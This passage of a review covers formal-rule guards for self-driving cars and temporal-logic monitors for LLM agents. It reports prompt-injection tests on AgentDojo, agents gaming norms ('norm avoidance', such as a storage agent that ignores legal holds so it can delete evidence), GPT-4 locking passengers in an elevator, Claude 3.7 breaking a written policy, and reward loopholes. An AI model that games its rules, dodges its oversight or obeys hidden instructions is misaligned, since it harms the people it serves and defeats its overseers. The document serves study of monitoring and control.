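| | Familiar, model alone | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, model alone | Unfamiliar, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
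| Routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score (progress, reduced for infractions) | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The guard improved results on unfamiliar routes and slightly worsened them on familiar ones, where the model needed little correction. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with vehicles fell from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%, and more runs timed out. The figures for the model alone come from a public leaderboard, so variation between runs could explain some of the difference.

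Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the corrections as safe by construction if perception is correct. But the guard gets much of its information about the scene from the network it corrects, so both can miss the same pedestrian. Radar partly makes up for this, since it can detect a solid object that the network fails to recognize.

The guard also can't find an alternative route. In one test, the model planned a path into the oncoming lane. No command to move forward satisfied the rules, so the car stopped and stayed there until time ran out.

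### Checking a language model's proposals

A system can generate several proposals and reject the unsafe ones. In *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a language model reads a description of the traffic and ranks three actions, each a combination such as "decelerate and follow the lane". A program translates each action into temporal logic. For example, "stop" becomes $\mathcal{F}\,\mathcal{G}\,(\text{standstill})$, which means the car eventually comes to rest and stays at rest. The program then adds the formalized traffic rules.

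For each action, the program calculates every position and speed the car could reach while following the formula and staying out of any space that other vehicles might occupy. If no such position and speed exist at some moment, it rejects the action and tries the next one. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe path, usually by braking.

The team demonstrated this with a car approaching a German intersection. When told to "drive faster", the language model GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right lane, but the vehicle ahead left the car with no reachable positions after 2.4 seconds. The second suggestion also failed. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, was safe but not lawful, because the car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids. The car therefore fell back on the fail-safe path.

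The reachable positions generally can't be calculated exactly, so Lin and colleagues use a set that is slightly too large. If this set is empty, the action cannot work. Otherwise, a safe path probably exists, but the calculation doesn't prove it. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the fail-safe path, which the system computes in parallel, and on other drivers staying within the physical limits and traffic rules the system assumes.

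In a highway simulator, the team compared the system with DiLu, an earlier driving agent based on a language model. These are the results for dense traffic on four lanes, with SANDRA allowing for everything other vehicles might do:

| | Runs without a collision | Steps without a collision or violation, out of 30 | Distance driven | Steps with fail-safe braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 8.0 | 95 m | none available |
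| SANDRA without traffic rules | 100% | 14.1 | 89 m | 7% |
| SANDRA with traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70 m | 27% |

Adding the traffic rules improved compliance, but the car still broke at least one rule in almost a third of the steps. Many runs began with the car already too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to brake hard. It covered about a fifth less distance as a result.

GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds on average to answer, and a car at 55 mph travels about 450 feet in that time. A small model running locally took 0.67 seconds. Checking the proposals took 0.03 seconds, and checking all 12 possible combinations of actions was still faster than waiting for either model. A program could therefore find the safe actions without a language model, which is useful mainly for choosing among them, for instance to suit a passenger's wishes.

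### Applying these methods to an approaching siren

None of the six studies tested a duty toward emergency vehicles. Most of their rules require a car or ship to slow down, keep its distance or stay in a lane. The siren duty also requires the car to find a place at the edge of the road, get there quickly and wait.

| Method | What it could contribute | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reward | Teach the policy the whole maneuver | The policy may still fail on a particular drive |
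| Action masking | Permit only maneuvers that reach the edge in time | In dense traffic, the program may find no such maneuver |
| Repairing the plan | Move the planned path toward the edge | The car may be unable to follow the altered path |
| Limiting the final command | Keep the car at the curb until the ambulance has passed | It can't steer the car to the curb |
| Checking several proposals | Reject any that don't end at the edge | If all fail, the car brakes in front of the ambulance |

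The strongest reason to train a policy on formal rules is that a limit on throttle and steering can't produce the maneuver itself. Runtime enforcement is best suited to simple prohibitions, such as not leaving the curb early, and to rules that change. If Michigan raised the speed reduction it requires for passing stopped emergency vehicles from 10 mph to 15, an engineer could change one number in a runtime guard and then test it, whereas a trained policy would need new rewards and more training before testing.

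Training and correction can be combined, but correction helps less when the guard makes the same mistakes as the policy. In a hypothetical example, a trained policy slows for pedestrians in 90 of 100 cases and a guard corrects 8 of the 10 failures, so the car complies in 98 cases. But if 5 of those 10 failures happened because the policy's network didn't detect the pedestrian, a guard that relies on the same network can't correct them, and the car can comply in at most 95 cases. A guard with its own sensors or a separately trained detector could correct some of those 5.

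A policy that trains with a guard attached may also come to depend on it, because the guard blocks the policy's worst decisions before they have consequences. Krasowski and Althoff discouraged this by subtracting half a point whenever the emergency controller was active, compared with 50 points for a collision. Engineers can also record every intervention as a failure of the policy and use the record to plan further training. If the guard often has to brake for pedestrians, for example, the next round should cover those situations.

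### Keeping the rule but missing its purpose

Cars running Waymo's recalled software sometimes drove past children to avoid obstructing school buses. A policy trained on a formal rule can make similar mistakes, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns the reward.

Dagda and colleagues' give-way check passes any action that begins the required slowdown, without checking whether the pedestrian gets across. In the worked example, a throttle of 0.2, the mildest slowdown that counted, earned the highest reward because it was closest to the recording. A car could pass the check, keep rolling and force the pedestrian to jump back.

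Huang and colleagues found a different side effect in their first reward, which covered only rule compliance. As the car neared its destination, it had less time left to earn rewards, so the critic assigned lower values to those positions. These values would have discouraged the car from arriving. They fixed this by adding a reward for progress.

Exceptions can also defeat a rule's purpose. German law forbids abrupt braking without good reason, presumably to protect the driver behind. Lin and colleagues' formula allows abrupt braking whenever the car performs a fail-safe maneuver. A car that repeatedly follows too closely and then has to brake hard would satisfy this formula every time, even though its own driving caused the emergencies. The separate rule on following distance should cover this behavior, but only if the engineers include that rule.

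Adding conditions to each formula helps with the failures engineers have thought of. To find others, they can use a program that played no part in the training to measure the result the law is meant to achieve. For the siren duty, a simulator could compare the ambulance's travel time with and without the car on the road. A car that pulled over correctly but blocked the only gap would satisfy the formula and still delay the ambulance. This measure can't replace the formula, because a car that never pulled over may not delay the ambulance on a wide road.

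## Lessons for writing norms for AI agents

Conditional duties also apply to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as answering email, paying bills or managing files. Engineers usually build an agent around a language model, which acts by calling tools ("send this email", "delete this file"). The record of those calls is a trace, which engineers can check much as they check a drive. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying how such agents must behave.

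### A duty to stop deleting files

In the US, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the evidence relevant to it. Suppose an agent manages a company's storage and routinely deletes old files. Its duty has the same five parts as the duty to pull over for a siren:

| Part | What the duty requires | Compared with the siren duty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company expects a lawsuit | Harder, because no sensor detects an expectation |
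| Response | Keep relevant files and switch off automatic deletion | Deletions are easy to detect, but relevance is not |
| Deadline | At once | Easier, because the agent can stop deleting immediately |
| Release | A lawyer confirms that the files are no longer needed | Easier to record, but it may take years |
| Exception | A lawyer approves a particular deletion | Easier, if the log includes approvals |

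The trigger depends on what people believe about the future. An angry email from a customer may or may not make a lawsuit likely. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) combines a logic of obligation with a logic of belief, so that whether a norm applies can depend on what an agent believes. This logic can express the trigger, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. The agent that needs the evidence may also not have it, for example if one agent processes the customer's email and another deletes the files.

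Companies usually handle this by having a lawyer send a written notice, called a litigation hold. Like California's electronic messages to robotaxi companies, the notice replaces a judgment call with a recorded event. But the legal duty begins earlier, when the company first expects the lawsuit. If an agent deletes files after the customer's threat but before the lawyer's notice, it satisfies a formula based on the notice even though the company has broken the law.

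With the notice as the trigger, a first attempt at the formula is:

$$\mathcal{G}\,\forall f\,\Big(\big(\text{delete}(f) \land \text{relevant}(f) \land (\neg\,\text{lifted}\ \mathcal{S}\ \text{hold})\big) \rightarrow \mathcal{O}\,\text{approved}(f)\Big)$$

Here $\forall f$ means "for every file $f$", and $\mathcal{S}$ ("since") is the counterpart of "until" for the past. The part in the inner brackets is true if a lawyer issued a hold at some point and nobody has lifted it since. The formula permits deletion only if a lawyer has approved it at some time ($\mathcal{O}$, "once"). It has a loophole:

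| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A lawyer approves deleting an old project folder |
| 5 | A customer threatens to sue over the project |
| 6 | The lawyer issues a hold |
| 9 | The agent deletes the folder |

The formula accepts this trace because the lawyer gave approval on day 1, before knowing about the dispute. Replacing $\mathcal{O}\,\text{approved}(f)$ with $\neg\,\text{hold}\ \mathcal{S}\ \text{approved}(f)$ fixes this by requiring an approval with no hold issued after it.

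Another gap remains. If the agent set the storage system months ago to erase everything older than 90 days, files will keep disappearing without any new call to the delete tool. This needs a rule that makes the agent do something:

$$\mathcal{G}\big(\text{hold} \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,1\,\text{hour}]}\,(\text{automatic deletion off}\ \mathcal{W}\ \text{lifted})\big)$$

This has the same form as the repaired siren formula, and the one-hour limit is just as invented as the ten seconds there.

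Neither formula defines "relevant". *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) splits each clause of a policy into requirements about place, time and the meaning of text, and checks them separately. For the file duty, the place and time requirements would cover where backup copies are and what happened after the hold. A lawyer or a language model has to judge whether a document concerns the dispute, because that depends on its meaning. A cautious reading has fewer drawbacks here than on the road, because the agent can keep every file that might be relevant and use a little more storage. It becomes a problem only when another duty requires deletion, for example if a customer is legally entitled to have personal data erased.

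### Checking each action before it happens

The closest link between the driving work and software agents is *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested on both. Each rule specifies an event, conditions to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, one rule requires the user's confirmation if the recipient is outside the user's family. Other rules stop the agent, substitute a different action or have the language model reconsider.

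With rules written by hand, the results were good in all three areas tested:

- An agent that writes and runs code tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333. Most of the others did not contain the flaw the instructions had asked for. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless.
- A simulated household robot stopped completing hazardous tasks altogether. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
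- The Apollo driving system obeyed the rules in all eight scenarios in which it had previously broken a traffic law or got stuck.

Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did less well. They prevented the failure in five of the eight driving scenarios and stopped 87% of the risky code. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, so almost three in ten hazardous actions got through. Some rules were too broad. When asked to prevent harmful spills, the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Other rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the configuration files named in its examples. A litigation rule with the same fault would protect only the folders it listed.

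These results suggest that the form of the rules transfers well from cars to software. But an AgentSpec rule acts at a single event and has no built-in way to express a deadline or a release. A programmer can write code that searches the agent's earlier steps, but has to do this separately for each rule. Newer systems, such as *VIGIL* (2026), apply temporal rules to the whole run.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) does this with formulas for finite traces. Its system, ContrAgent, can require an approval before a refund or a confirmation after one. If the agent issues a refund without confirming it, the duty to confirm stays pending. At the end of the session, the system reminds the agent and records a violation if the agent still doesn't confirm the refund.

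The end of the session thus serves as the deadline, which avoids the problem of a driver who "responds" to a siren ten minutes late. It is the wrong boundary for a litigation hold, which may last through thousands of sessions. The company therefore has to store the hold outside any single session and load it into each new one.

ContrAgent did well on a test of customer-service procedures, with 40 tasks in each of seven areas such as banking and healthcare. All the agents used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

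| How the agent received the procedure | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% |
| As text in its instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Through a second language model that judged each call | 24% | 98% |
| Through ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Newer models may follow written procedures better. The test also suits formal rules, because it gives each procedure as explicit constraints with numerical thresholds, leaving little to interpret. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software they built on.

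### Logs that leave out approvals

A monitor for AI agents gets the name and inputs of each tool directly, without interpreting camera images. But it also needs the facts that make an action lawful, and these are often missing from the log.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran monitors on recordings from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads. Their five general rules required prior approval for risky kinds of action, such as payments and deletions. The rules flagged 70% of the successful attacks, but also 29% of the 123 runs without an attack.

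The false alarms were mostly due to the recordings. None of the 6,899 runs could have contained an approval, because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. A rule against unapproved payments therefore became a rule against all payments. Because the exception can never apply, the rule looks worse kept than it is, which is the opposite of the effect of vacuous satisfaction. In τ-bench, a customer-service test whose agents must ask before changing anything, 52.5% of runs included the user's permission before the change.

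Kekatos and colleagues reduced false alarms in the banking tasks by replacing the payment rule with a more informative one, which allowed payments to anyone already in the account records. The rate fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, though there were only 25 of these, and detection also fell, from 79% to 70%. The researchers could not test deadlines because the recordings included the order of events but not their times. A company that wants to monitor the file duty would have to log the time of each hold, approval and deletion, and which files each one covers.

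### Law as a standard for agents

Several legal scholars argue that much of the content of formulas for AI agents should come from law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that as agents improve, they will be able to do more things that would be illegal if a person did them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them official power.

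An agent is not a legal person, so it is unclear how a legal duty could bind it. *Law-Following AI* proposes that agents could have legal duties without the full rights of persons, an idea that Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines critically in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid the question, which is to design an agent to follow the rules that would apply to a human in its position, whether or not they legally apply to the agent. If a manager ordered the storage agent to destroy evidence, it would delete the files if it only followed instructions, but would refuse if it were designed this way.

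Kolt and colleagues prefer law to rules that companies write for themselves because, in a democracy, law comes from a public process. Courts have also worked out its details in real disputes, and legislatures keep it up to date. Formal rules lose that last advantage because someone has to rewrite the formula whenever the law changes.

They treat law as a lower bound, because much harmful conduct is legal. They also accept that an agent should not obey every law, and give laws supporting genocide as a clear example. Letting agents choose which laws to follow would be dangerous too. In a discussion of the earlier post *Law-Following AI 1*, its author likewise argued for obeying a defined set of laws rather than all of them. Someone then has to choose that set, much as someone has to rank the rules a car follows.

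### Formal rules and company specifications

AI companies already write norms for their models, but in ordinary language. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a Model Spec, which ranks instructions in a "chain of command" and requires compliance with applicable law. Companies use such documents in training, and some models can also consult them before answering.

Rules in ordinary language can cover matters for which nobody has a formula, such as honesty or respect for privacy, and a model can apply them to situations their writers never imagined. But different models may apply the same rule differently. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They asked five open models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from Claude's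 2023 constitution, which Anthropic has since revised. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules, in over 85%.

One rule required the reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge when the reply is, for example, a cake recipe. The original rules asked which of two replies was better, and He and colleagues reworded them as absolute requirements, which probably increased the disagreement.

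They also tried rewriting rules to make them clearer. To measure disagreement, they used entropy:

$$D = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the share of judges who give verdict $y$. If five judges agree, $D$ is 0. If they split four to one, it is 0.72, and if they split three to two, it is 0.97. For this test, they had one model judge each reply using 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law. One rule said that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Changing this to "not promote or condone" them cut the average entropy from 0.27 to 0.03.

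Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, but the change would matter to a lawyer. The new version replaces a requirement to act with a prohibition. A cake recipe now complies automatically, and so does a neutral answer to someone planning cruelty. The original rule's real fault was probably that it had no trigger. "If the user proposes cruelty, discourage it" would exempt the recipe and keep the duty. He and colleagues observe that Anthropic's published training method includes no explicit check of whether a rule applies to a given situation. Dividing each rule into a trigger and a response could therefore improve company specifications even if nobody translates them into formal logic.

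Formal rules are useful because checking the same trace against them always gives the same verdict, whichever model the agent uses, and outsiders can inspect them. They can also reveal violations that checking only the final outcome would miss. Xiao and colleagues examined customer-service runs that ended with the correct database entries. In 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs, the model messaged the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the written policy forbade.

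That violation sounds harmless, but under a true-or-false verdict it counts as much as an unapproved refund. Formal rules are most useful for the few actions that are easy to identify and hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. A written specification can cover the rest, including how the agent should explain a refusal.

### How agents differ from cars

Driving is unusually well suited to formal rules because each road has one traffic code and a car is in one state at a time. But the storage agent might work for a Texas company, keep files in Ireland and handle a complaint from Japan. Kolt and colleagues list possible grounds for choosing which law applies: the location of the system, its servers, its developer, its user and the people affected.

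A car also has few controls, while an agent can destroy a document by deleting it, overwriting it, letting a storage subscription lapse or asking another agent to delete it. A rule about only one tool misses the other methods. In a second set of recorded attacks, 136 of 483 ended with an action outside the five kinds that Kekatos and colleagues' rules covered. Some attacks involve no malicious tool call, for example because the harm is in the agent's written reply. These made up 82% of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed.

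An AI agent can usually wait before acting, whereas a driver with an ambulance behind has only seconds. A deletion, for example, can almost always be delayed for a few days. Many agents can therefore ask a person first, which would be useless for most driving decisions. This only works if the person answers correctly, which the remote assistant in the Austin school bus case did not. People who receive hundreds of requests a day may also start approving them without reading them.

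### The problem of literal compliance

Critics often object that formal norms encourage agents to follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. The risk is greatest when the rule is part of training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) trains agents with a "normative supervisor", which translates the current situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic. A theorem prover checks whether the agent has violated a norm, and the agent is penalized if it has. Neufeld reports that this works whatever the size of the penalty. But the agent learns to avoid what the prover classifies as a violation, which may differ from what the norm was meant to prevent.

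Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses the term "norm avoidance" for one version of this, in which an agent learns to game the norms. In some of the test settings, the agent can itself bring about the condition that makes a norm stop applying. A storage agent could do something similar by never opening messages from the legal department. It would then receive no holds and could delete anything without violating the formula.

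One reply is that ordinary language doesn't prevent this either. He and colleagues gave GPT-4 the role of an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot from letting humans come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the elevator to protect them.

Kolt and colleagues add that legal systems have long experience with people who exploit loopholes. Courts can reject absurd readings, and professional rules forbid lawyers to make frivolous claims. Kolt and colleagues suggest training AI systems in legal reasoning so that the systems also consider a rule's purpose, though they think current systems are not yet good enough at such reasoning.

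These replies show that literal compliance is a problem for written rules in general, but training an agent against a fixed formula still carries its own danger, because it gives the agent many chances to find the gaps. Companies can reduce that danger by delivering holds through a channel the agent can't ignore and by staging lawsuits the agent can't distinguish from real ones. After each staged lawsuit, they can compare the archive with a copy made before the threat arrived, which would reveal missing files however the agent got rid of them.
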